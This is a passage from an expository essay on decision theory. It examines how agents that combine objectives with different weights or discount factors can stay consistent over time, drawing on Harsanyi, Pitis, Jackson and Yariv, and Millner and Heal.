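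The other main objection is that a sum does not reflect how evenly the agent serves its objectives. With equal weights, 10 for one objective and 0 for the other scores the same as 5 for each. *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions* (Epstein and Segal, 1992) cites Amartya Sen's argument that a measure of social welfare should also reflect how widely people's utilities differ. Taking the square root of each utility before adding would favour even results, but Pitis notes that the expected values of the transformed numbers no longer represent the original rankings. Any rule that rewards evenness in this way must give up at least one of Harsanyi's premises.

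### Majority voting

Voting uses only rankings, so it doesn't require comparing utilities. Suppose three components rank the options A, B and C, from best to worst, as ABC, BCA and CAB. The first and third prefer A to B, the first and second prefer B to C, and the second and third prefer C to A. Each option therefore loses to another by two votes to one. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785.

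If the components vote on two options and then put the winner against the third, the order of the votes decides the outcome.

| First vote | Winner | Second vote | Final choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | A | A or C | C |
| B or C | B | B or A | A |
| C or A | C | C or B | B |

The option that enters last always wins, so whoever sets the order effectively makes the choice.

The cycle can also make an agent abandon its plans. Suppose that A is available only today, and B and C only tomorrow. Today a majority prefers C to A, so the agent waits for C. Tomorrow a majority prefers B to C, so it takes B, even though a majority ranks B below A, which it passed up. No ranking has changed, since a majority already preferred B to C today. Like Jay with his three jobs, the agent prefers another plan to whichever one it adopts, which leaves it open to a money pump.

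Majority voting among an odd number of components never produces a cycle if the options lie along a line, such as more or less money to save, and every component likes an option less the further it lies from its favourite. No such guarantee exists in general. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that a rule cannot always produce a transitive ranking of three or more options if it compares each pair using only the components' rankings of that pair, follows their unanimous preferences and lets no single component decide every comparison.

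Harsanyi's sum avoids the cycle because it uses the strength of preferences as well as their order. Suppose the first component scores A, B and C at 10, 9 and 0, the second at 0, 10 and 1, and the third at 5, 0 and 10. These scores fit the rankings that produced the cycle, but the totals are 15, 19 and 11, so the sum ranks B first, A second and C third. This works only if a point represents the same strength of preference for all three components, and voting was meant to avoid that comparison.

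### Tossing a coin for the worst-served objective

An agent that wants to serve its objectives evenly might choose the option that maximises the lowest expected value among them. Suppose it has one indivisible good to give to one of two objectives, and the good is worth 1 to the objective that receives it. If the agent gives the good to objective 1, the expected values are 1 and 0, so the lowest is 0. If it tosses a fair coin to decide, each objective has an expected value of 0.5, so the agent prefers to toss.

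Suppose the coin comes up heads, and objective 1 wins. The smaller of the two objectives' expected values is now 0 if the agent hands over the good and 0.5 if it tosses again. An agent that applies its rule afresh after every toss will therefore keep tossing and never hand over the good. Both objectives end up with 0, although the first toss gave each an expected value of 0.5.

The preference for tossing comes from an objection to Harsanyi that Diamond (1967) made in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*. He considered a government with one indivisible good and two people with equal claims to it. If giving it to A is as good as giving it to B, the independence axiom makes a coin toss as good as either. But many people prefer the toss because it gives both people a chance. Epstein and Segal turned this preference into an axiom and used it in place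 of independence in the overall ranking. Together with their other axioms, it makes overall value a quadratic function of the individual utilities. In its symmetric form, the function rises with average utility and falls with the variance between people. With two people, it can be as simple as the product of their utilities.

The repeated toss seems to show that this preference is incoherent. In *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (1989), Machina replied that such arguments assume what Peter Hammond called consequentialism, the principle that a choice should depend only on what can still happen. *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences* (1990) quotes Machina's point that consequentialism is essentially a dynamic version of the separability that agents who violate expected utility already reject. If the agent cares about the chances it gave each objective,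 the toss it has already made should still affect its choice.

Epstein and Segal give a formula for counting it. Let V be the agent's original way of valuing prospects, q the branch that did not happen, and α the probability that q had. After the toss, the agent values each remaining prospect p at

V*(p) = V(αq + (1 − α)p)

The agent still judges the whole lottery, including the branch where tails would have given the good to objective 2. If it gives the good to objective 1 after heads, each objective's overall chance is 0.5. If it tosses again instead, objective 1's overall chance falls to 0.25 and objective 2's rises to 0.75. Tossing again would therefore lower the smaller chance from 0.5 to 0.25, so the agent hands over the good as planned.

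Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, use the same numbers to argue against a second toss. They also describe a harder case, in which the agent can either give the whole good to one person or toss a coin between two others, which loses a little of the good. Before the toss, the agent may prefer tossing as the fairer distribution of chances. After the toss, it can no longer give the other two equal chances, and it would do more good by giving the whole good to the first person. An agent that foresees this change of mind will not toss at all. Bradley and Stefánsson consider this conclusion too pessimistic. In their view, having a chance is a benefit in itself, and going back on the result would destroy that benefit, so the agent has a reason to honour the toss.

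Counting past chances requires a date from which to count them. In 1975 Harsanyi asked why a bureaucratic lottery should be fairer than the "great biological lottery produced by nature". Epstein and Segal accept that a further toss may be pointless if nature has already made one, but their theory does not specify the starting date, so an agent that starts counting just after the first toss will toss again.

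Diamond's case persuades many people because A and B are individuals to whom a government can be unfair. It is less clear that the traveller would be unfair to amusement by never giving it a chance against sleep. The case is more persuasive when objectives stand for people, as they do for Pitis's household robot, which serves Alice and her husband Bob.

### Non-linear scores and memory

Multi-objective reinforcement learning uses non-linear scoring, such as taking the smaller of two values, when a weighted sum would allow too low a score on one objective. An agent that uses non-linear scoring may need to remember how much reward it has already accumulated on each objective, even in a deterministic environment.

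Suppose an agent scores a plan by the smaller of its two objectives' total rewards. On Monday, objective 1 receives 4 units and objective 2 receives none. On Tuesday, the agent can give 2 units to each objective, or none to the first and 3 to the second. The first option leads to totals of 6 and 2, and the second to totals of 4 and 3, so on Monday the agent plans to take the second. If on Tuesday it scores only the rewards still to come, the first option scores 2 and the second scores 0, so it switches to the first. Many reinforcement-learning agents choose actions based only on the current state. The designer can keep such an agent to its plan by adding the running totals to the state.

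When chance is involved, remembering running totals is enough to keep an agent consistent under some scoring rules but not others. An agent can score each possible final result and then average the scores. If it scores each result by the smaller of the two objectives' values, a coin toss for an indivisible good is worth 0, because one objective always ends up with nothing. The agent therefore never wants to toss. This rule satisfies expected utility over whole histories, so the agent can carry out its plans if it remembers the totals. But the rule violates Pareto indifference. A toss that gives either both objectives 1 or both 0 has an average score of 0.5, while a toss that gives 1 to just one of them scores 0, even though each objective has an even chance of 1 in both cases.

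An agent can instead compute the expected total for each objective and then score those totals, as the agent that keeps tossing the coin does. This satisfies Pareto indifference but violates independence. The agent's plans then depend on branches that never happened, which running totals don't record.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, ask when a single reward signal can express an agent's goals, and one of their examples shows the same difficulty. An agent values a high total reward but subtracts a penalty for variance. It first receives 0 or 1 at random, then chooses 0 or 1. If the penalty is large enough, the best plan is to choose the opposite of the first reward, which guarantees a total of 1 but requires the agent to remember what it received. Even if the agent remembers receiving 1, it will abandon the plan if it recalculates the variance from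 that point, because choosing another 1 now guarantees a total of 2.

Limits on averages can make an agent abandon its plan in the same way. A common design maximises one objective while keeping the expected value of another within a limit. For example, a driverless taxi might have to be as fast as possible while using at most 10 units of energy per trip on average. Half the time the road is clear, and the trip uses 6 units. The other half there is a traffic jam, and the taxi can take a detour that uses 14 units or a slower route that uses 10. Before setting out, it plans to take the detour whenever there is a jam, for an average of exactly 10. Once in a jam, it recalculates, finds that the detour would now exceed the limit, and takes the slower route. The jam is new information, but the plan had already allowed for it, so the reversal is dynamically inconsistent.

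Bowling and colleagues formulate an axiom against such reversals, which they call sequential consistency. Let h be a possible history, A and B two prospects that could follow it, and C a prospect in which h may occur. The expression h·A means that h is certain and A follows. C[h → A] is the prospect C, changed so that A follows if h occurs. The axiom requires that

h·A is better than h·B if and only if C[h → A] is better than C[h → B]

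The ranking of two continuations must be the same whether h is certain or only possible. The taxi violates this because it prefers the detour when a jam is possible and the slower route when a jam is certain. Independence implies sequential consistency, which Bowling and colleagues think is much harder to reject.

Bowling and colleagues hold that what could have happened but didn't should not affect what an agent does next. Machina's reply requires the agent to reject this principle, because for Machina those unrealized possibilities can be part of what the agent cares about. For example, an agent that protects its worst-served objective wants a fair toss if heads was certain from the start, but should hand over the good if heads came up in a fair toss. Such an agent can still carry out its plans, as long as it remembers the chances it has already given.

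### Priority orders with a tolerance

A strict priority order avoids these problems. The agent compares options by the first objective alone and considers the second only if the first is exactly tied. Under a common discount factor, adding the same first step before two continuations doesn't change which is better, or whether they tie, on either objective, so the agent's plans are consistent. A strict order violates only one expected-utility axiom, continuity, because no gain for the second objective can make up for the smallest loss to the first. Bowling and colleagues point out that Melvin Hausner dropped this axiom in 1953 to extend utility theory to several dimensions.

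Exact ties are rare, however, so the second objective hardly ever affects the choice. A designer might therefore allow a tolerance, so that the agent considers every option within 10 per cent of the best on the first objective and picks the one that is best on the second. Suppose a tourist wants above all to have money left at the end of a trip, and after that to be comfortable. She starts with 100 units and makes five stops. At each stop she can take a free bed or spend a tenth of her remaining money on a better room.

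If she applies the tolerance once, before leaving, she has to finish with at least 90 units. She plans to take the better room at the first stop and free beds after that. But if she recalculates at the second stop, the most she can finish with is 90, so her minimum drops by 10 per cent to 81. Taking the better room again is now acceptable, and she abandons her plan. If she keeps doing this, she has 100 × 0.9⁵, or about 59 units, after the fifth stop, although she never gave up more than 10 per cent at a time.

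She can prevent this by remembering the original limit of 90. If she knows there will be five stops, she could instead reduce the tolerance to 2 per cent per stop, which guarantees that she finishes with at least 90. But a better room always costs 10 per cent of her money, so she would never take one and would come home with all 100 units. Remembering the limit lets her use the whole tolerance wherever it brings the most comfort. If the limit applies to an average over uncertain outcomes, however, she faces the same problem as the taxi.

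A tolerance can also cause preference cycles at a single moment, as it does for Jay, who puts pay first but ignores small differences in it.

### Bargaining again from a new position

Two components can also choose a plan by bargaining. Each has a fallback, the value it would get without an agreement. Under a standard solution that John Nash proposed in 1950, they choose the plan that maximises the product of their gains over their fallbacks. This rule doesn't require comparing utilities between components, because multiplying all of one component's values by 10 multiplies every product by 10 and leaves the best plan unchanged.

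Suppose two components have 10 units of money to spend this year and another 10 next year. Each values a unit at 1, with no discounting, and both fallbacks are 0. The Nash solution gives each of them 10 units in total. The first component wants to buy something available only this year, so they agree that the first will receive this year's money and the second will receive next year's.

When the second year comes, they bargain again. If they ignore what happened in the first year and both fallbacks are still 0, they split the remaining 10 units equally, and the totals become 15 and 5. The first component may do even better if its purchase has improved its fallback. Suppose it is now entitled to 4 units for upkeep unless both agree otherwise, while the second component would still get nothing. If x is the first component's share, they maximise

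(x − 4)(10 − x)

which gives x = 7. The totals are then 17 and 3, and the second component gets less than a third of what it was promised for the second year. If it had foreseen this, it would have refused to wait, and the purchase might never have happened.

The components keep to the original plan if they still measure their gains from the original fallbacks and count what they have already received. They then maximise (10 + x)(10 − x), which is largest at x = 0, so the second component gets all of the remaining money, as agreed.

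When the plan includes a lottery, remembering past gains is not enough. Epstein and Segal give an example with two people, one indivisible unit of health and two units of money. Health is worth 10 to whoever gets it, one unit of money is worth 2, and two units are worth 3. The rule is to maximise the product of the two expected utilities. The best plan is to toss a coin for the health and give each person one unit of money. This gives each person an expected utility of 7, for a product of 49.

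Suppose person 1 wins the toss, and the planner applies the rule again before paying out the money. The original plan now gives utilities of 12 and 2, with a product of 24, while giving all the money to person 2 gives 10 and 3, with a product of 30. The planner therefore abandons the plan, even though it has counted the health that person 1 received. If it also counts the branch in which person 2 would have won, giving all the money to person 2 now gives expected utilities of 6 and 7.5, with a product of 45. The original plan's product is 49, so the planner keeps to it and gives each person one unit of money.

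## Why objectives with different time preferences clash

An agent that maximizes a weighted sum of its objectives with fixed weights sticks to its plans as long as the objectives all share one discount factor. Pitis gives the example of an agent that chooses every day between work and play, which it discounts at different rates. The pleasure of play is mostly immediate, and the agent cares much less about playing tomorrow. The benefits of work are delayed anyway, so working tomorrow is worth nearly as much to the agent as working today.

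An agent chooses between play and work every day, forever. A day of play gives the play objective a reward of 0.5, and a day of work gives the work objective a reward of 0.3. The daily discount factor is 0.5 for the play objective and 0.9 for the work objective, and both objectives have a weight of 1. A reward of r every day is worth r/(1 − γ) at a discount factor of γ, so playing every day is worth 0.5/0.5 = 1, and working every day is worth 0.3/0.1 = 3. Starting work tomorrow instead of today reduces the 3 to 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, and starting the day after tomorrow reduces it to 0.81 × 3 = 2.43.

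| Plan | Value for play | Value for work | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play every day | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Work every day | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Play today, then work every day | 0.50 | 2.70 | 3.20 |
| Play today and tomorrow, then work every day | 0.75 | 2.43 | 3.18 |

Playing today and working every day after that is the best of all possible plans, including those not in the table. One day's choice doesn't affect the options on any other day, so the agent can choose the better activity for each day separately. Today's play is worth 0.5 and today's work 0.3. Tomorrow's play is worth 0.25 and tomorrow's work 0.27. For the day after, play is worth 0.125 and work 0.243, and work is worth more on every later day too.

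The next day, however, the agent faces the same numbers, so it plays again and puts off work by another day. If it makes a new plan every morning, it plays forever. This is the worst of the four plans in the table, and on each of those days the agent would have preferred to work every day from then on.

Strotz's advice to choose only among plans that one will actually follow doesn't help here. Suppose the agent foresees that it will play on every later day, whatever it does now. Playing today is still worth 0.5 and working 0.3, so the agent plays.

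### How averaging produces present bias

Objectives can clash in this way even when they value the same thing. Suppose two objectives value the same payments, one with a discount factor of 0.5 and the other with 0.9, and the agent weights them equally. The agent's discount for each delay is then the average of the two objectives' discounts for that delay.

| Delay in days | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
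| Discount factor of 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| Discount factor of 0.9 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Average | 1 | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.43 |
| Fall in the average since the previous day | | 30% | 24% | 19% |

The percentage in the last row shrinks towards 10 per cent, the rate of the patient objective, whereas with a constant discount factor it would be the same every day. It shrinks because the impatient objective gives distant payments so little weight that it hardly affects how the agent ranks them. At a delay of three days, the impatient objective contributes only about 15 per cent of the total.

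Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, describe a couple, Constantine and Patience, with discount factors of 0.5 and 0.8. Ten units today are worth a combined 20 to the couple, and 15 units tomorrow are worth 19.5, so they take the 10. If both payments move back a day, the totals become 13 and 13.35, and the couple would rather wait for the 15. Jackson and Yariv prove that any weighted sum of people's utilities is present-biased if it gives positive weight to at least two people with different discount factors and everyone has the same utility function for each period. With discount factors spread evenly between 0 and 1, the combined discount for a delay of t is 1/(1 + t), a standard formula for hyperbolic discounting. An economist who treats a varied population as one average person may therefore find present bias even if every member is consistent.

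Averaging may also explain present bias within one person, but Halevy's experiment is poorly suited to detecting it. Suppose a student has two objectives with weekly discount factors of 0.95 and 0.99. To delay receiving $100 by a week, she would want about $103.09 if the delay began now and $102.92 if it began in four weeks. The 17-cent gap is easy to miss, though it would be larger if the discount factors were further apart.

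### Pitis's impossibility theorem

Pitis also asks whether any other rule could combine such objectives without this problem. In his model, the agent moves between states, and each action determines the probabilities of the next state. A prospect is a state and a policy to follow from there. His theorem has four premises.

1. Each objective's ranking of prospects satisfies the axioms of expected utility, and so does the overall ranking.
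2. All these rankings are dynamically consistent.
3. The overall ranking satisfies Pareto indifference, as in Harsanyi's theorem.
4. The rule works for any set of objectives that satisfy the first two premises, and each objective can affect the overall ranking.

Pitis proves that no rule satisfies all four if the agent has at least three policies and none of them is a random mixture of the other two.

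The proof calculates one quantity in two ways. By the first two premises, the value of taking an action and then following a policy is an immediate reward plus a discount factor times the value of following that policy from the next state. By the first and third, overall value is Harsanyi's weighted sum, with the same weights in every state. Take two policies that could follow the same action, and let D₁ and D₂ be the differences between their values for objectives 1 and 2 after the action. The immediate reward is the same for both policies, so it cancels out. Before the action, discounting each objective separately and then adding gives an overall difference of

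w₁γ₁D₁ + w₂γ₂D₂

while adding first and then discounting by the overall factor γ gives

γ(w₁D₁ + w₂D₂)

These must be equal for every pair of policies. If the two policies are equally good under objective 1 but not under objective 2, D₁ is 0, so γ₂ must equal γ. If they are equally good only under objective 2, γ₁ must equal γ. Pitis finds both kinds of pair by supposing that the objectives rank three policies in opposite orders. For each objective, some random mixture of its best and worst policies is as good as the middle one, and he chooses the objectives so that these mixtures differ. The two objectives must therefore have the same discount factor, but the fourth premise allows them to have different ones.

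When tomorrow comes, the agent that puts off work will value play 0.2 more than work, but today it values tomorrow's play 0.02 less than tomorrow's work. Multiplying 0.2 by a positive discount factor can't produce a negative number. Making the agent more patient in some situations than in others doesn't help, because the theorem already lets discount factors vary with the state and the action.

### What the theorem means for scalar rewards

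Pitis argues that his theorem pushes the reward hypothesis to its limits. This hypothesis, from reinforcement learning, is that an agent can pursue any goal by maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward. Pitis's example has one state and two actions, play and work, so a reward that depends only on the state and the action consists of two numbers. If play has the higher reward, the agent should play forever, and if work does, it should work forever. No pair of rewards makes playing once and then working better than both.

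The problem is a lack of memory, so a single reward can still work if the state records enough of the agent's history. For example, if the state also records whether the agent has played before, the designer can give a high reward for the first day of play and a low one for any later day. Pitis proposes an expanded state of this kind, with one extra number for each objective. The theorem therefore rules out only rewards that depend solely on the original state and action. The combined reward has to depend on history (it is "non-Markovian"), even though each objective's own reward does not.

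Pitis sees his results as justifying the weighted sum when all the objectives share one discount factor. He notes that earlier work on combining tasks in reinforcement learning assumed equal time preferences without justifying that assumption. Designers sometimes choose a discount factor because it helps the agent learn. If that is the only reason two objectives have different factors, giving them a common factor doesn't override anything the designer values.

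### A similar result without probabilities

Jackson and Yariv reached a similar conclusion without using lotteries or expected utility. They studied groups whose members share one stream of consumption, and suggested that their results also apply to one person with several motives. Each member has a constant discount factor and a utility function for consumption in each period. The group ranks streams by a smooth utility function of its own, which doesn't have to be a sum of the members' utilities.

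Jackson and Yariv impose two conditions on the group's ranking. The first is unanimity: the group prefers one stream to another if every member does. The second, which they call time consistency, combines stationarity with a rule about periods in which two streams are identical. Changing both streams in the same way in such a period must not affect how the group ranks them. They prove that a ranking can meet both conditions only if it uses the discount factor of one member. If all the members have different discount factors, the group must copy one member's ranking. The published version, *Collective Dynamic Choice* (2015), concludes that every efficient and non-dictatorial way of combining the members' utilities is time-inconsistent.

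To see why a compromise fails, suppose two members have discount factors of 0.5 and 0.9, and the group uses 0.7. A proposal would add 48 units of utility today, remove 140 tomorrow and add 100 the day after.

| Discount factor | Value of the change |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 48 − 70 + 25 = 3 |
| 0.7 | 48 − 98 + 49 = −1 |
| 0.9 | 48 − 126 + 81 = 3 |

Both members want the change, the impatient one for today's gain and the patient one for the later gain. The group, with a discount factor of 0.7, rejects it because tomorrow's loss outweighs the two gains combined. Jackson and Yariv's proof shows how to construct such a case for any group discount factor that differs from every member's.

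This example needs three dates. If a choice involves only two dates, or only single payments, a group can use the average discount factor without breaking either condition. In the talk slides *Collective Dynamic Choice*, Jackson and Yariv (2012) suggest that this may help explain why people look consistent in simple tasks but not in more complicated life decisions.

Majority voting doesn't let the member with the middle discount factor decide, even though that might seem fairer. If a third member has a factor of 0.7, the other two outvote her on the change in the table. Jackson and Yariv also show that majority votes on such streams can form a cycle.

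Economists already knew parts of this result. According to Jackson and Yariv, Stephen Marglin in 1963 and Martin Feldstein in 1964 noted how hard it is to find a constant discount rate for a planner who serves people with different time preferences. Stéphane Zuber later showed that a planner's preferences can be both stationary and consistent only if everyone has the same discount factor. His setting allows each person a separate stream of consumption, but Jackson and Yariv's theorem holds even if everyone must share one stream, as is the case when the competing motives belong to a single person.

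### Planners in the laboratory

In *Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab*, Jackson and Yariv (2014) also tested how people make such choices for others. They report that three quarters of their subjects were present-biased and fewer than 2 per cent were time-consistent. Millner and Heal object that the experiment tested only stationarity.

According to the 2011 working paper, 60 subjects at the University of California, Los Angeles, each made 38 choices that determined how much other participants, in groups of three, earned. Blue, red and grey tokens stood for consumption in the first, second and third periods. A group member with a discount factor of 0.9 received 1 cent for a blue token, 0.9 cents for a red one and 0.81 cents for a grey one. The subjects usually saw only the resulting payoffs, but choices were much the same in additional sessions that showed the tokens and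 discount factors.

In one pair of choices, members 1 and 2 had discount factors of 0.2 and 0.9, and member 3 received 80 cents in every case.

| Option | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 105 tokens in period 1 | 105 | 105 | 80 | 290 |
| 160 tokens in period 2 | 32 | 144 | 80 | 256 |
| 105 tokens in period 2 | 21 | 95 | 80 | 196 |
| 160 tokens in period 3 | 6 | 130 | 80 | 216 |

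The subjects chose between the first two options and, separately, between the last two. Anyone who maximises the total will take the earlier tokens in the first choice and the later ones in the second, as more than a third of the subjects did. Over three such pairs of choices, 75 per cent were present-biased, and only one subject was consistent. The others favoured the future or showed a mixture of reversals. Just under a third chose as if they cared only about the total, and the rest also seemed to dislike unequal payoffs. The 2012 slides mention 96 subjects instead of 60, but the published paper reports the same shares as the 2011 version.

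Nobody in this experiment had to wait for anything, and the subjects were dividing money among other people, so their own impatience could not have caused the present bias. This supports Jackson and Yariv's claim that combining different time preferences is enough to produce it. But the experiment cannot show whether one person's motives combine in the same way.

### Whether every date should count alike

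Millner and Heal accept that a non-dictatorial group ranking can't be stationary if the members have different discount factors. But they argue that Jackson and Yariv infer time inconsistency from this only by assuming time invariance. Any two of stationarity, time invariance and time consistency imply the third, so a group without stationarity can still have either of the other two, but not both.

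Pitis's theorem relies on a similar assumption. Its second premise is that the ranking of policies depends on the agent's current state but not on how the agent got there. He points out that the impossibility disappears without this premise, because the weights of the objectives can then change with history in a way that preserves the plan.

The objectives themselves don't determine whether to keep time consistency or time invariance. The play objective ranks future plans the same way whether the agent discounts them from today or from some day last week, because changing the starting date multiplies all its values by the same number. But that number does affect how much play counts when the agent adds the values of play and work. Millner and Heal conclude that the choice between the two properties is normative.

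In Pitis's example, an agent that must do the same thing every day does best by working, which is worth 3.00. If it instead plays today and works from tomorrow, the plan is worth 3.20 today and still 3.00 from every later day, so it seems to do no harm. But the same argument will apply tomorrow, and the agent can accept it today and reject it tomorrow only by treating today as special.

Millner and Heal contrast the case of the twin sisters, where the day of the inheritance is a natural starting point, with that of a nation that discovers oil. In each period, the citizens then alive decide how much to extract, and some care more than others about future generations. Earlier citizens have no say, so Millner and Heal expect each generation to apply its own weights afresh. They are describing what is likely to happen, without claiming that it is fair.

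An agent whose objectives stay the same is more like the sisters, because both objectives are present at every date. But it may have no obvious date to start counting from. Someone who has put off work for years could count from this morning just as easily as from the first day of the job.

### Whether there is one correct discount factor

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that all the objectives use the same probabilities. Pitis defends this by letting the agent apply its own probabilities to every objective. He asks, without answering, whether there might also be an "objective" time preference. If there were, the agent could use it for every objective and avoid the impossibility.

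Some differences in discounting reflect differences in risk. Jackson and Yariv cite Martin Browning's estimate, from Canadian data, that the wife of a 65-year-old man can expect to live about 50 per cent longer than her husband. If the couple value later years differently only for this reason, they can agree on a common discount factor and treat their chances of survival separately.

Risk could also explain the low discount factor for play. Suppose both objectives have a factor of 0.9, but each night there is a 4 in 9 chance that the opportunity to play disappears for good. Play tomorrow is then worth 0.9 × 5/9 × 0.5 = 0.25, as in the original example. But the best policy is now to play whenever possible and work otherwise, and the agent never has a reason to abandon it.

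If the objectives really have different discount factors, a common factor overrides at least one of them. In Pitis's example, play is worth 0.5 a day and work only 0.3, so any common factor makes the agent play every day. The agent becomes consistent, but it behaves just as it did when it kept putting off work. The designer could prevent this by giving work more weight, but would need a separate reason to do so.

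A common discount factor can also make the agent reject an option that is better under both objectives, as the group with a factor of 0.7 did. Defending that decision would require arguing that both objectives give the future the wrong weight.

### Whether the overall ranking must follow expected utility

Pitis needs the expected-utility axioms to derive the weighted sum, and Diamond's coin toss gives a reason to doubt the independence axiom. But rejecting independence isn't enough to avoid the conflict, because Jackson and Yariv's streams involve no chance. Their theorem also applies, for example, to an agent that takes the square root of each objective's value before adding.

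An agent that gives up continuity and ranks its objectives in a strict priority order stays consistent even if their discount factors differ, because it never adds their values together. But if it puts work first, it works every day, and play matters only when two plans are exactly equal for work. This is very close to letting one objective dictate every choice.

Majority voting gives up transitivity instead. The result of a vote between any two streams stays the same over time, but the results across several pairs can form a cycle. An agent could also give up completeness and rank plans only when all its objectives agree. It would then never reverse a ranking, but its rankings wouldn't help it choose between work and play today, because its two objectives disagree about which is better.

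## Weights that change with history

An agent whose objectives have different discount factors can stay consistent over time if it gives up time invariance and lets its weights change. The calculation behind Pitis's impossibility theorem also shows how the weights must change.

### How the weights must move

Let c and d be two continuations that could follow action a, and let D₁ and D₂ again be the differences between their values for the two objectives after a. Before a, the agent prefers c if

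w₁γ₁D₁ + w₂γ₂D₂ > 0

After a, with new weights w₁′ and w₂′, it prefers c if

w₁′D₁ + w₂′D₂ > 0

These conditions agree for every pair of continuations only if the new weights are proportional to w₁γ₁ and w₂γ₂. The agent must therefore multiply each weight by its objective's discount factor at every step. It can also multiply all the weights by the same positive number without changing any ranking.

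Millner and Heal prove this for any number of people with constant discount factors. After t steps, person i's share of the total weight is

w_i γ_iᵗ / Σ_j w_j γ_jᵗ

where w_i is the starting weight. *On the time consistency of collective preferences* (2016) likewise concludes that groups with different discount factors can be consistent once their weights may vary with time. Pitis proves a "possibility theorem" that also covers discount factors that depend on the state and the action. In that case, the weights depend on what the agent has been through as well as on how many steps it has taken.

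In his example of work and play, both weights start at 1, and after the first day they are 0.9 for work and 0.5 for play. Working from then on is worth 0.9 × 3.00 = 2.70. Playing once more and then working is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 2.70 = 2.68, so the agent works. These totals are the original values of the two plans, 3.20 and 3.18, minus the 0.50 the agent already received from the first day's play, so the ranking is the same as the day before. A day later the weights are 0.81 and 0.25. Working is then worth 2.43 and playing once more first is worth 2.31, so the gap has grown from 0.02 to 0.12.

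If the agent had worked on the first day, the weights would have changed in the same way, so it would have worked on the second day too and never had its day of play. With constant discount factors, the agent follows a schedule that starts on the first day, and does not track how much it has played.

### What the agent has to remember

An agent that chooses between two activities every day for 30 days has more than a billion possible histories. Pitis adds one number per objective to the state so that the agent doesn't have to store its history. Each number starts at 1, and at each step the agent multiplies it by γ_i/γ, where γ_i is the objective's discount factor and γ is the discount factor of the overall ranking. An objective's current weight is its starting weight times this number.

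A single reward can then depend on these weights. If γ is 0.9, the weight for work stays at 1, and the weight for play falls each day to 5/9 of its previous value. A day of work therefore always earns 0.3, while a day of play earns 0.5 on the first day, 0.28 on the second and 0.15 on the third. An agent that maximises this reward plays on the first day and works every day after that.

The designer has some freedom in choosing γ. Pitis mentions setting it to the highest of the individual discount factors, or choosing it so that the weights always sum to 1. Either choice rescales all the weights by the same factor, so it doesn't affect what the agent prefers after any given history. The choice matters only for comparing futures that follow different histories, and Pitis leaves open how an agent should make such comparisons.

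In *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences*, Bahmani, Paul and colleagues (2026) show that an agent with constant discount factors needs to remember even less. Their agent acts on behalf of several people, its principals, and maximises the sum of their discounted utilities. In one example, Alice and Bob own a hotel that earns each of them $3 million a year. They can expand it once. Each would lose $1 million that year and earn $6 million a year afterwards. Alice's discount factor is 2/3 and Bob's is 1/3, so Alice would expand at once and Bob never would.

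In any year, postponing the expansion to the next year costs Alice $0.67 million and earns Bob $1.67 million, both discounted to that year. The changing weights determine which effect is larger after weighting.

| Years waited so far | Alice's weight | Bob's weight | Weighted effect of waiting another year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | +1.00 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 | +0.11 |
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.11 | −0.11 |

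The agent waits two years and then expands, for a combined value of 14.11. An agent with fixed weights would be in the first row every year and would never expand, for a combined value of 13.50. An agent without memory can do slightly better than that by expanding with a probability of one in four each year, which gives 13.67.

Bahmani and colleagues prove that an agent in this kind of problem needs no memory beyond a count of its steps. After some finite number of steps, it can permanently adopt the strategy that is best for the most patient principal and consider the other principals only to break ties. Allowing a counter also makes the best strategy easier to find. A computer can find it in time that grows moderately with the size of the problem, unless two discount factors are extremely close. By contrast, deciding whether a strategy without memory can reach a given combined value is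 NP-hard, which means nobody knows an efficient method that always works.

### The power of the first date

The objective with the highest discount factor soon dominates. If two objectives with discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5 start with equal weights, the first has 64 per cent of the total weight after one step, 95 per cent after five and 99.7 per cent after ten. Suppose the agent in Pitis's example gets a chance on the eleventh day to play in a way that is worth 100, which is 200 times the usual amount. It will choose an ordinary day of work worth 0.3 instead, because the play has a weighted value of 0.098 and the work 0.105. The agent would have made the same choice on the first day, when play ten days away counted for almost nothing, and to be consistent it has to let the first day's preferences decide every later choice.

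For Millner and Heal's twins, this seems fair. A consistent planner gives each sister half of the inheritance and never needs to redistribute it. Suppose that each sister's utility in a year is the logarithm of what she spends, that money earns no interest, and that Ada's yearly discount factor is 0.9 and Bertha's 0.97. Ada then spends 10 per cent of her remaining money every year, and Bertha 3 per cent. After ten years, Ada has 0.9¹⁰, or 35 per cent, of her half left, and Bertha has 0.97¹⁰, or 74 per cent, of hers. The planner has multiplied the sisters' weights by the same factors, so if an equal division was best at the start, the planner now has no reason to move any money.

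Millner and Heal offer two justifications for counting from the day of the inheritance. Ada may still get some satisfaction from remembering how she spent her money, in which case a planner who looks only at the future leaves out part of her welfare. Or the day may matter morally, whether or not she remembers anything. They also point to a 2014 study of household spending, in which Adams and colleagues rejected the hypothesis that households act on one discount factor with fixed weights, but found considerable support for a model with different discount factors and changing weights. Adams and colleagues took this as evidence of inconsistency, while Millner and Heal think it shows that many households are consistent and take account of each member's utility over a lifetime.

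Pitis argues against applying the rule over long periods. Preferences change, and he thinks people alive today should not have to carry out their ancestors' preferences. He considers giving weight to every generation's preferences, but finds that this doesn't solve the problem if the future is infinite and utilities are bounded. The weights must add up to a finite total, so beyond some date the remaining weights are negligible even when combined, and a limited number of early generations still decides everything. He thinks treating all dates exactly alike overcorrects, because it rules out even the first day of play.

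His argument is strongest when new people replace the old or the objectives themselves change. Neither happens in the basic example of work and play, where the only possible complaint on behalf of a later day is that it came later.

### Two compromises

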